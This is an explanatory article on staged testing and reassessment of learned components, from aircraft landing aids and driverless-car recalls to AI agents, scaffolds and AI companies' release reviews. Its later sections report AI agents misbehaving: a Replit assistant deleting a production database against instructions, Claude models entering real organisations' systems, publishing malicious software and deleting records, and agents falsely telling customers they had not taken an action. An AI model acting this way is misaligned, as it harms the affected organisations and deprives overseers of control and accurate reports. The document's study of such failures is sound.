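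The second stage matters because the network installed in the aircraft isn't quite the one its developers trained. Engineers convert it to run on the aircraft's processor, sometimes storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), calls for evidence about the trained network, the converted version and its integration into the aircraft. It doesn't address how much evidence is enough for a function of a given criticality, which the landing aid's maker would need to know.

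Flight-test crews begin with a small range of speeds, heights and weather, called the envelope, and widen it as the results come in. They might first abandon each approach at 200 feet in clear daylight, then go lower, and then try crosswinds and haze. This works well for the loads on a wing, which usually change smoothly with speed, so measurements at 300 knots help predict the loads at 310. A network's errors needn't change smoothly. A network might detect the runway from 2,000 metres and from 1,800 metres but miss it from 1,900, where a shadow seems to cut off one corner of the runway.

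### From simulator to open road

Carmakers have more stages because they can test among ordinary traffic before handing over control.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the car handles thousands of variations of a scenario, including crashes | Road users who behave in ways nobody programmed |
| Hardware in the loop | Late messages and overloaded processors | Whether real sensors pick up the scene correctly |
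| Test track | How real sensors, tyres and brakes perform in a staged conflict | Situations nobody thought to stage |
| Silent running | Errors in real traffic, at no risk to anyone | What would happen if the car acted on its error |
| Supervised fleet | How other road users react to the car | How an event would have ended if the driver hadn't stepped in |
| Open fleet | Rare events, and mistakes by remote staff | Events too rare for the distance driven so far |

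In silent running, the automotive version of shadow mode, the new software runs in the car without controlling it. Suppose it would have braked a second earlier than the driver did. Engineers can see the disagreement, but not whether the car behind would have stopped in time. They can find that out with a fleet of cars that the software drives under human supervision, but each time a driver takes over, they need a simulator to estimate what the car would have done next.

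Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover most of this work. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a bug in the code. Engineers following it integrate and test in three steps: first the software with its hardware, then the complete system, then the system in the vehicle. They also inject faults, for example by cutting a sensor's signal, and confirm that the system meets its safety goals when installed in the vehicle. The recommended methods depend on a rating from A to D, where D is the strictest, whereas in aviation A is the strictest.

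A network that mistakes a traffic cone for a pedestrian may be working as designed. ISO 21448 (2022) covers dangers of this kind, which arise because the design isn't good enough for the situation. Engineers test the hazardous scenarios they know about, search for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They keep watching for new hazards once the cars are in service.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies both standards to AI. It adds safety requirements for the learned component, controls on its datasets, tests of the model before and after integration, and monitoring in service. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. None of the three documents sets a minimum number of test miles for all driving systems.

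### Tests added for learned components

Ordinary integration tests compare a system's output with a known correct answer. For a learned component, engineers often lack that answer or can't tell which inputs will make it fail, so they add other kinds of tests.

The simplest is the fixed reference dataset that Lavin and colleagues recommend. Every version processes the same images, so engineers can compare results image by image. Suppose versions 12 and 13 of the landing aid's network each fail on 100 of 10,000 images. The totals match, but version 13 might have fixed 30 old failures and introduced 30 new ones. A reviewer can learn much more from the 30 new failures than from the unchanged total. The dataset becomes less useful if developers tune each version to it, because the score then improves without the network getting better on other images.

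A metamorphic test checks how outputs relate to each other, so engineers can use it without knowing the true answer. For example, if they have a photograph of a runway but no record of where the aircraft was, they can change the photograph and compare the network's outputs for the two versions.

| Change to the image | What the network should do |
|---|---|
| Move everything 10 pixels right | Move all four runway corners 10 pixels right |
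| Flip the image left to right | Report the mirror image of the original corners |
| Darken the image slightly | Leave the corners almost where they were |
| Paint over the runway | Produce a result that the system discards |

A network can pass the first three tests and still be wrong. If it has mistakenly picked out a taxiway, shifting the image 10 pixels right moves the taxiway by the same amount, and the network's output shifts to match. These tests detect inconsistency, so they work best alongside a smaller set of images with known positions.

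Engineers can also corrupt the data on purpose to test whether the flight computer detects the fault. They might repeat an old frame, delay the images, swap the feeds from two cameras or smear the picture as if the lens were dirty. If an aircraft is flying at 70 metres a second, an image that freezes for half a second leaves the reported position 35 metres behind the actual one.

In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023), Smith, Martinez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, extend this to deliberate attacks. They recommend that an independent team examine the learned component inside its larger system. An attacker might swap the saved model file or change the threshold at which the system acts, and neither requires skill in machine learning. The researchers also recommend comparing the training images with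 a sample from the place where the system will work. For the landing aid, this could reveal that a fleet's cameras sit higher than those that took the training images.

To test for regressions on critical scenarios, engineers keep a list of dangerous cases that every new version must pass. The list might include a wet runway at sunset, a parallel taxiway and every failure from earlier versions. A pass shows that old problems haven't returned in the form in which they were recorded. It shows less about similar cases, especially if engineers retrained the network until it passed.

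### A neural network on a modified F-15

NASA flew a neural network that kept learning in the air, with the aim of helping a pilot keep control of a damaged aircraft. The test aircraft, an F-15 called the NF-15B, had extra control surfaces and a research computer connected to its flight controls. The computer had no duplicate to take over if it failed.

The flight controls calculated how the aircraft should respond to the pilot's stick and compared this with its actual response. The network adjusted its corrections during flight to reduce the difference. It posed a harder problem than the landing aid's network because ground tests couldn't cover every set of weights it might reach in the air.

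According to a NASA fact sheet, engineers tried the software on a ground test bench for flight controls, then installed it in the aircraft and flew in a limited envelope. They simulated control surface failures, choosing only those the aircraft could handle safely at subsonic speeds. They also evaluated the same flight conditions in a simulator to check whether the system behaved as predicted.

The programme tested two kinds of failure in 2006. In one, the software behaved as if a stabilator, a tail surface that moves as a single piece, had frozen. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes describe this failure in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*. In the other, the software suddenly made the aircraft less stable, as damage might. Pilots flew with the same failure with the network's adaptation on and off, so the engineers could isolate the adaptation's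 effect. NASA planned to judge the results on the Cooper-Harper scale, on which pilots rate an aircraft's handling from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable).

Burken, Hanson and colleagues report in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that the system showed potential when the aircraft became unstable, but gave little or no improvement when a control surface failed. It was also prone to pilot-induced oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's response and make the swings larger.

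That problem depends on the pilot as much as on the network, so an engineer could run the network on a test bench for months and never see it unless someone was also flying. Burken and colleagues later changed the adaptive system. Such a change requires repeating the tests with pilots, even if the rest of the aircraft stays the same.

### Learned agents on the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. The US military used it to test AI agents that had learned air combat in simulation. According to *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developers loaded their agents onto the aircraft in early December 2022 and made several flights over several days. Less than three years earlier, the programme's algorithms were flying only simulated F-16s.

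DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the team had made 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software by September 2023. That averages nearly 5,000 lines per flight. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, the agents began with defensive manoeuvres and later flew nose-to-nose against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, a speed at which an aircraft covers that distance in little more than a second.

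Safety pilots on board could switch the agent off, and the aircraft also had a safety trip system, a form of runtime monitor. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory calls this system key to faster testing because it lets the team update an agent with data from one flight and fly it again within hours without creating airworthiness problems. In Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), programme leaders mention uploading new software while the jet was flying.

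This is good evidence for limited reassessment. The team trained agents in simulation and used each flight to check how far the simulator differed from reality. The team could leave the aircraft's basic airworthiness case unchanged because it relied on the protections around the agents. But those protections needed full assurance, and any flight-critical changes outside the agents also needed checking.

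The flights are much weaker evidence that the agents were safe. Their stated purpose was to show that the team could test the agents safely, and officials declined to say how often the X-62A beat the human pilot. Even if all 21 flights had used identical software, the absence of crashes would only rule out, at 95% confidence, a crash rate above 13% per flight. A test crew can also end an exercise whenever the trip system activates, whereas a crew whose landing aid disconnects 100 feet above the runway has much less room to respond.

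### How many test hours are enough?

The 3/*n* limit from the landing aid's safety case applies to hours as well as approaches. If dangerous failures happen at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−λ*n*), which again falls to 5% when λ is about 3/*n*. If one failure occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*. The last column assumes ten test aircraft that each fly 1,000 hours a year.

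| Limit to demonstrate | Hours needed with no failures | Hours needed with one failure | Time with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4,700 | About 4 months |
| One in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 470,000 | 30 years |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 300,000 years |

Flight tests can therefore support a modest limit on how often the landing aid fails, but not the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

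Under ISO 26262, carmakers can use service history as evidence at 70% confidence instead of 95%. After *n* hours without a relevant incident, this lowers the upper bound on the incident rate from 3/*n* to 1.2/*n* per hour. The standard's strictest level still requires 1.2 billion hours without such an incident.

Redundancy can help if the failures are independent. Two independent channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours would both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if one in every 1,000 failures of the first channel has a cause that also disables the second, such as fog that hides the runway from two cameras, the joint rate is about one in 100 million hours, ten times the limit of one in a billion. The maker has to justify independence separately, because the test hours for each channel don't establish it.

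Simulated hours are easy to accumulate, but they provide evidence only about conditions that the simulator reproduces. If it omits reflections from wet tarmac, no number of simulated hours will show how the system handles them. Flight hours can also be a misleading measure. The landing aid's operating domain runs from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway, which an aircraft flying at 70 metres a second crosses in about 80 seconds. A ten-hour flight with one approach therefore tests the camera no more than a one-hour flight with one approach, so the maker should count approaches instead of hours.

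### May a retrained model keep the old hours?

Agogino and colleagues describe retraining as replacing one static model, whose weights don't change in use, with a new one. On a strict reading, the new model starts with no flight hours. If the maker retrains every three months, its ten test aircraft will log 2,500 hours with each version. Those hours support a limit of about one failure in 830 hours, and that limit won't improve with later versions.

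Letting each version inherit everything would be too generous, since retraining can break something that used to work. A more defensible approach is to find out where the two versions differ. Suppose version 12 has 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, and the maker kept all the camera images. For simplicity, suppose the camera was in use throughout. The maker could then proceed as follows:

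1. Run version 13 on the recorded images and mark every hour in which its output differs from version 12's by enough to affect the rest of the aid.
2. Keep the old evidence for the hours in which the outputs match. There, version 13 would have flown the aircraft in the same way, so the failure rate is still below about one in 100,000.
3. Test version 13 in a closed loop under conditions like those in the marked hours, because the old recordings don't show where its different output would have led.

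If the versions differ in one hour in every 1,000, the maker marks 300 hours. After 300 new hours in those conditions without a failure, the maker can be 95% confident that the failure rate there is below 3/300, or 1% per hour. Those conditions make up a thousandth of all hours, so they add at most one failure per 100,000 hours overall. The combined limit is two failures per 100,000 hours, with at least 90% confidence because it adds two 95% limits. The maker needs 300 new hours instead of 300,000.

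The calculation assumes that the old recordings resemble future use. If the maker retrained version 13 to serve new airports, the old hours provide no evidence about those airports. The maker also has to choose how large a difference counts, and a threshold set too high would miss small errors that add up over an approach. Still, supporters of limited reassessment can use the calculation to justify credit for old hours instead of assuming it.

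### Waymo's school bus recall

Recalls of driverless cars show that faults can get through a full series of tests. As it expands, Waymo uses closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The company also reviews each software release before deployment. In late 2025 it still had to recall 3,067 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses.

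The cause was an interaction hazard between an existing feature and a new software release. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the existing feature keeps its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus. The car then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

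The feature hadn't caused this behaviour before the new release. An engineer who compared the old and new predictions on recordings might have found the new ones more accurate. Finding the problem required running the new prediction and the older feature together, and continuing the scenario long enough after the car stopped for the bus, because a test that ended at the stop would have passed.

Monitoring of cars in service detected the first known event on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October. Waymo began installing a correction on the affected cars on 5 November and had corrected all of them by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions.

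The correction did not end the violations. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter from the school district in Austin, Texas, which had recorded 19 violations. Five came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. Some of the cars involved may not have had the correction yet, since installation continued until 17 November.

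According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. The remote assistant was part of the system, so a software test that supplied the right answer in the assistant's place would not have revealed this failure.

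NHTSA began reviewing the correction in November 2026. It has found that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The problem therefore continued, but the rate of incidents could still have fallen, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the correction and the later period was probably much longer. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, though citations count only the violations that someone noticed and pursued.

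### Recalls over freeways, floods and smoke

Waymo has had more trouble with closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars passed ramp closure signs and entered construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. Some of the software failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

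Waymo restricted freeway driving again and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed down when it detected that the car might be in one. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. A second recall covers 4,488 cars, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways.

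Each correction may have worked for the events that prompted it. The Phoenix events involved signs at ramps, and the Bay Area events involved gaps between cones. Construction crews close lanes in many other ways, so replaying the known failures would have been a poor test of how the cars would handle the next closure. It's hard to judge how much the June update helped from a count of incidents without knowing how many closures the cars encountered. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's regulator wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before allowing them back onto freeways. Waymo has gone back a stage, to freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

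On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. The sensors and learned software apparently worked, and a test of flood detection would have counted this as a success. The recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers 3,791 cars. As an interim remedy, Waymo began on 20 April to keep them off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Narrowing the operating domain protected passengers before engineers had a final correction, but it did not make the cars stop for floodwater.

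Zoox, another driverless taxi company, recalled 105 vehicles after an empty vehicle drove into heavy smoke at the scene of a fire on 20 June 2026, then braked hard while trying to steer away. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox found no other event of this kind and released new software on 15 July.

Zoox will find it hard to show from service alone that the update worked. The affected software had been on the road for 58 days when the event happened. If such events occur about once every 58 days, the fleet would have a 37% chance of going another 58 days without one even if the update did nothing. To be 95% confident that the rate had fallen, Zoox would need about 174 days without an event. That would take until early January 2027, assuming the same amount of driving and no further changes to the software.

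## AI agents built around stable tools

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of learned component behind a chatbot, that can act by using tools. The model writes out its next step, such as looking up an order. Ordinary software, called the scaffold or harness, reads that text, carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next step. The scaffold also controls which tools the model can use, what is kept in its memory, how many steps it may take and whether a person has to approve an action.

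An agent's tools are often much older than its model. Suppose an online shop builds an agent to answer customers' emails, using a database, a mail server and a command line that the shop has run for fifteen years without serious trouble. The tools' code stays the same, but the learned component chooses what they do, whereas in the landing aid it supplied one more input to the flight computer.

### What the tools' records assumed

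Fifteen years of service show that the tools work when the shop's staff and its other programs use them. Both used the tools in regular ways that nobody wrote into a specification.

| What the record assumed | How it held before | What the agent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | An employee sent a few dozen emails a day, so someone noticed a mistake early | The agent can send thousands before anyone looks |
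| Judgement | The database deletes whatever an administrator selects, and administrators knew the live data from a test copy | The agent may confuse the two |
| Order of calls | The shop's website always checked a customer's identity before opening an account | The agent picks the order |
| Source of instructions | Commands from the shop's login came from the shop's staff | The agent may act on a request it read in a stranger's email |

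None of these rows involves a faulty tool. A database meets its specification when it deletes the wrong records on request, so these are interaction hazards. STPA would suit them because it identifies when an instruction is dangerous, whether or not any part has failed.

### Ten tools and 100,000 sequences

Suppose the agent has ten tools and usually answers an email in five calls. Any tool can come at any step, so there are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible five-call sequences. Testing each tool separately takes ten tests, and testing every ordered pair takes 100. At a minute per sequence, the shop would need 69 days to try all 100,000 once, with a single choice of customer, amount and address.

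Most of these sequences are harmless or pointless, such as looking up the same order five times. But one tool reads customer records and another sends mail outside the company, and the shop allows both because the agent needs them to answer questions about orders. Then a supplier writes to ask what customers have complained about. The agent reads the complaints and sends back a summary that includes the customers' names and addresses. This leaks customer data, even though the shop had permitted every call.

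The agent reads a customer record at some point before sending mail in 8,146 of the 100,000 sequences. In the other 91,854, this never happens. The agent never reads a record in 9⁵ = 59,049 of them, and in the remaining 5 × 9⁴ = 32,805 it first reads a record at one of the five steps and sends no mail afterwards.

The shop could avoid testing every sequence by having the scaffold block mail to anyone except the customer whose record the agent has read. Engineers can verify this rule like any other code, and it covers all the sequences, but the shop has to think of the danger first. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI says that after trouble with a model built for long tasks, it wants safeguards to check what outcome a sequence of actions is leading to, as well as whether the rules allow each action.

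### The same model in different scaffolds

If the scaffold can prevent a leak, a model's test results may depend heavily on the scaffold. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested this in a simulated bank. The bank has 13 tools that make changes, such as refunding a fee, and six that only look things up. Its 40-section manual paraphrases EU rules, including a customer's right to withdraw from a loan within 14 days. Four language models each handled 156 cases in each of five scaffolds, for a total of 3,120 conversations.

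The basic scaffold is a tool loop, in which the model makes one call at a time with the whole manual in its context. The second is a fixed workflow, in which the bank's software does the lookups and the model then decides what to do. The third makes the model search the manual for relevant sections. The fourth adds a long, harmless customer history to the tool loop, and the fifth has a second copy of the model approve or block each change and message. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent did everything required and nothing forbidden.

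| Model | Fixed workflow | Tool loop | Manual by search | Long history | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-flash | 88.5% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 85.9% | 92.9% |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 93.6% |
| gemma-4-31b | 93.6% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 92.3% |

The Qwen model ranks first when it works with a reviewer and last when it has to search the manual. A bank that tested models in one scaffold and deployed them in another could therefore pick the wrong model. But deepseek-v4.1-flash scored about the same in every scaffold, and the difference in the scaffold's effect between models was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07). The models were also of moderate size and ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so stronger ones might vary less.

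The simulated tools always did what the agent asked, so their own records would have been perfect. The agents handled the order of calls well, and in three of the scaffolds they never broke an ordering rule, such as checking identity before disclosing a balance. They did much worse at counting days. Adding a reviewer that used the same model lowered the share of conversations with a violation from 9.6% to 6.4%, but agents were right in 66.7% of the loan-withdrawal cases with or without it, probably because the reviewer made the same mistake. A few lines of ordinary code to count the days would probably help more.

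In an exploratory analysis, Huyut found that in 26% of violations, the agent told the customer it had not taken an action that it had just taken. Someone who checked only the conversations would have recorded these as correct refusals. The tools' logs showed the actions the agent had taken, which is a good reason to score an agent from its logs.

Studies of other tasks disagree about how much the scaffold matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a benchmark of software repairs on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks in one scaffold and 34% in another. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) predicted a gap of at least 10 points between the best and worst scaffold for at least one model on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and file handling. According to *Mingbird* (2026), the gaps reached 28 points.

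*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that changing the scaffold moved a model's success rate by only 0 to 8 percentage points, but the amount of text processed per solved task differed by up to 40-fold. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in success across the 642 tasks that every run attempted. Differences between models explained 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds 0.3%.

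It would be easy to conclude from 0.3% that the scaffold hardly matters. Suppose half the runs use one scaffold and half another, the overall success rate is 50%, and the two scaffolds' rates differ by *d*. A pass-or-fail result with a 50% success rate has a variance of 0.25, and the scaffold contributes *d*²/4 of it:

share explained by the scaffold = (*d*²/4) / 0.25 = *d*²

A share of 0.3% therefore corresponds to a gap of about 5.5 points, and a share of 1% to a gap of only 10 points. The shop would care about either gap. An average over several models can also hide opposite effects, like those of searching the manual in Huyut's bank.

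The choice of scaffold probably matters most when one of the options suits the task badly. *Beyond the Model* (2026) also found that the benefit of an elaborate scaffold tends to shrink as models get stronger, though not always steadily. Some models may be too weak to use it, and the strongest can solve many tasks without it.

Researchers have also kept the scaffold fixed and changed the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that one coding scaffold solved 49.0% of tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with the later Opus 4. Another scaffold's success rate rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Opus 4.5. Over several model generations, changing the model can matter more than most changes to the scaffold.

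Some failures come only from the connection between parts. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two scaffolds gave agents a different version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grading software used. In 13 trials, an agent rebuilt a component for its own version and the grader then crashed, which was not the model's fault. Both versions could be sound but incompatible, like the metric and English units on the Mars Climate Orbiter.

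### Consistency over repeated runs

A database normally returns the same answer to the same query if the data haven't changed, but an agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one configuration of a coding agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent's average quality score was stable, at about 67 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.94, but it passed only 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them in all five.

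*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) distinguishes two measures that a single run can't separate. One is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, and the other is the chance of success in every attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, they are:

at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

success every time = *p*ᵏ

If *p* is 0.9 and the agent makes five independent attempts at a task, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.999%, and the chance that all five succeed is 59%. A reported success rate of 90% could mean that the agent always solves 90% of the tasks and always fails the rest, or that it solves each task on 90% of attempts. The shop would much prefer an agent that always fails the same tasks, because it could find those tasks and give them to its staff.

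The largest of these studies, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 models from three companies on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, with five runs per task and one scaffold for each set. Where possible, it turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words. It scored consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04.

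Consistency was low for every model. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose considerably while overall reliability improved only slightly. The models coped well when Rabanser and colleagues made tools return errors, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. The most recent models broke rules less often. The researchers used the same scaffold throughout each set of tasks, so these results don't show how much a better scaffold could help.

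### Deleted data and a misconfigured test

Rabanser and colleagues mention press reports that an AI assistant from Replit, a coding platform, deleted a production database, which a live service depends on, despite instructions not to. If this second-hand account is right, the model disobeyed an instruction, and the scaffold had also given it access that allowed the deletion. A read-only login would have blocked the deletion and returned an error message.

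Anthropic has published first-hand accounts of agents that damaged or entered real systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes incidents in which a Claude model was being tested on finding a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. The prompt said that the model had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected, and the models got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic judged this "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models.

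In September, Anthropic changed that diagnosis after finding a fourth incident and studying the first three in more depth. For part of this work, it restarted the models from points in the original runs and edited the evidence they saw. If a false belief about the environment had caused the behaviour, clearer evidence should have stopped it.

| Model | What it did | What the reruns showed |
|---|---|---|
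| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, while writing that it was in a simulation | Clearer evidence made little difference, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, then copied user data and deleted records | It went ahead much less often when clues showed that nobody had authorised the attack |
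| An internal research model | Broke into a company's system, then stopped on realising that it was real | It carried on in most reruns, so the stop may have been luck |

Anthropic now identifies two faults in the models, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing) and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. Both explanations can be true, because either proper isolation or a more careful model would have prevented the harm. Fixing only the isolation would leave the models' faults in place the next time an environment is misconfigured.

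A separate case is evidence that the models were partly to blame. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain those actions.

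Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident to compare models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. A new model version can therefore make a large difference even when nothing else changes. These are Anthropic's findings about its own products. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate the incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff.

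### Rating the deployed agent

Several proposals from 2026 would rate the readiness of the deployed agent as a whole. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) calls readiness "a system property" and proposes an index of four scores, each from 0 to 100. The scores cover the agent's behaviour in tests, the quality of its instructions and other context, its compliance with rules, and the organisation's ability to monitor and control it.

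By default, the index is the geometric mean of these scores, which is the fourth root of their product. This gives a weak area more weight than an ordinary average would. Scores of 90, 90, 90 and 30 average 75, but their geometric mean is 68. Some faults, such as misuse of a tool, also cap the index below the level needed for release, whatever the other scores, and missing evidence blocks release too. These rules avoid the SRL's worst flaw, which was that six irrelevant mature parts could offset one immature detector. But Bousetouane works for the company that makes the tool, and validated the index on unseen test cases from the same tool, which is weak evidence that the index predicts failures in service.

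*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates one released version of an agent from 0 to 7 stripes. It checks 40 capabilities, including whether a run has a step limit and whether consequential actions wait for approval. Each capability gets a rating from 0 to 3 and a separate grade for the strength of the evidence. An agent can't exceed two stripes unless actual runs demonstrate its safety behaviours. The result lapses with the agent's next release, and ratings based on runs with an outside provider's model also lapse when the provider changes the model.

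In a first trial, language models judged 30 public agents from their code and documentation. Seventeen agents received one stripe and one received two. The judges couldn't decide the other 12, because they had not seen the necessary files. Naik and colleagues then checked whether the levels were reproducible:

| What changed between the two assessments | Agents that kept the same level |
|---|---|
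| New judges, same evidence | 27 of 30 |
| New judges and, for most agents, different evidence | 11 of 22, no better than chance |

The disagreement seems to come mainly from the choice of evidence, since changing only the judges made little difference. Each set of judges saw a limited selection of files, and a level could depend on whether the file with the step limit was among them. Two careful assessors could therefore give the shop's agent different levels if they opened different folders. Naik and colleagues say that they have not yet validated the levels and that nobody should use them to approve an agent for deployment.

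In the trial, six of the seven ready-made frameworks for building agents failed the safety requirements. Three of them failed only because a safeguard they include is off by default. Switching it on makes the agent safer without changing its model or tools.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeated runs, separate results for qualities such as consistency and rule compliance instead of a single score, and minimum results set before the tests begin. This is the most useful of the three for a release decision, because a weak result stays visible and the developer can't lower the minimums afterwards. Someone still has to choose those minimums, which is hard.

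### Reviews between research, staff use and release

AI companies also have to decide when a model may move from one setting to another. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review before each move.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers | Training without live internet access, and a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds |
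| Internal deployment | OpenAI's staff | Alignment tests and close monitoring of behaviour |
| External deployment | The public | Safeguards against misuse and misalignment at large scale |

These stages resemble the steps from laboratory to operational environment on NASA's scale and can expose problems in the same way. In July, OpenAI described a model for long-running tasks that failed during limited use by staff in ways its earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

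In the research stage, developers test a model early because they don't know what it can do, and they may switch off safeguards to measure its full abilities, as Anthropic did in its cybersecurity tests. The least understood models then run with the fewest protections, so safety at this stage depends mostly on containment.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from the same month, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first outside groups to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. That should help with the problem of a developer reviewing its own work. But none of these reviews covers the online shop's database or refund rules, so the shop still needs a review of its own agent.

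### Four changes to the shop's agent

The three views on reassessment give different advice when the shop changes something.

| Change | Reassess the whole system | Reassess what the change affects | Maintain a safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model version | Test the complete agent again | Test everything the model chooses, and keep the tools' own records | Results from runs with the old model become stale, but checks on logins and spending limits remain valid |
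| A new tool for cancelling orders | Test the complete agent again | Test the tool and the sequences that include it | Reopen every claim that relied on the agent being unable to cancel an order |
| Permission to refund €500 instead of €50 | Test the complete agent again | Test larger refunds and find whatever relied on the old limit | The measured error rate may still hold, but the claim that the errors are affordable needs new support |
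| A reworded prompt | Test the complete agent again | Test the tasks that the new wording affects | Results become stale unless an agreed plan covers the change |

When an agent gets a new model version, a limited reassessment saves little work beyond retesting the tools, because the model chooses every tool call. Assessors don't need to recheck whether the database stores data correctly, but every earlier result about how the agent uses the database is in doubt.

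Adding an eleventh tool raises the number of possible five-call sequences from 100,000 to 161,051. An impact analysis would start with the extra 61,051, which all contain the new tool. It should also cover the old sequences, because the new tool's description becomes part of the model's input and may lead the model to cancel an order that it would previously have refunded. The shop therefore needs to repeat some of its old tasks with the new tool available.

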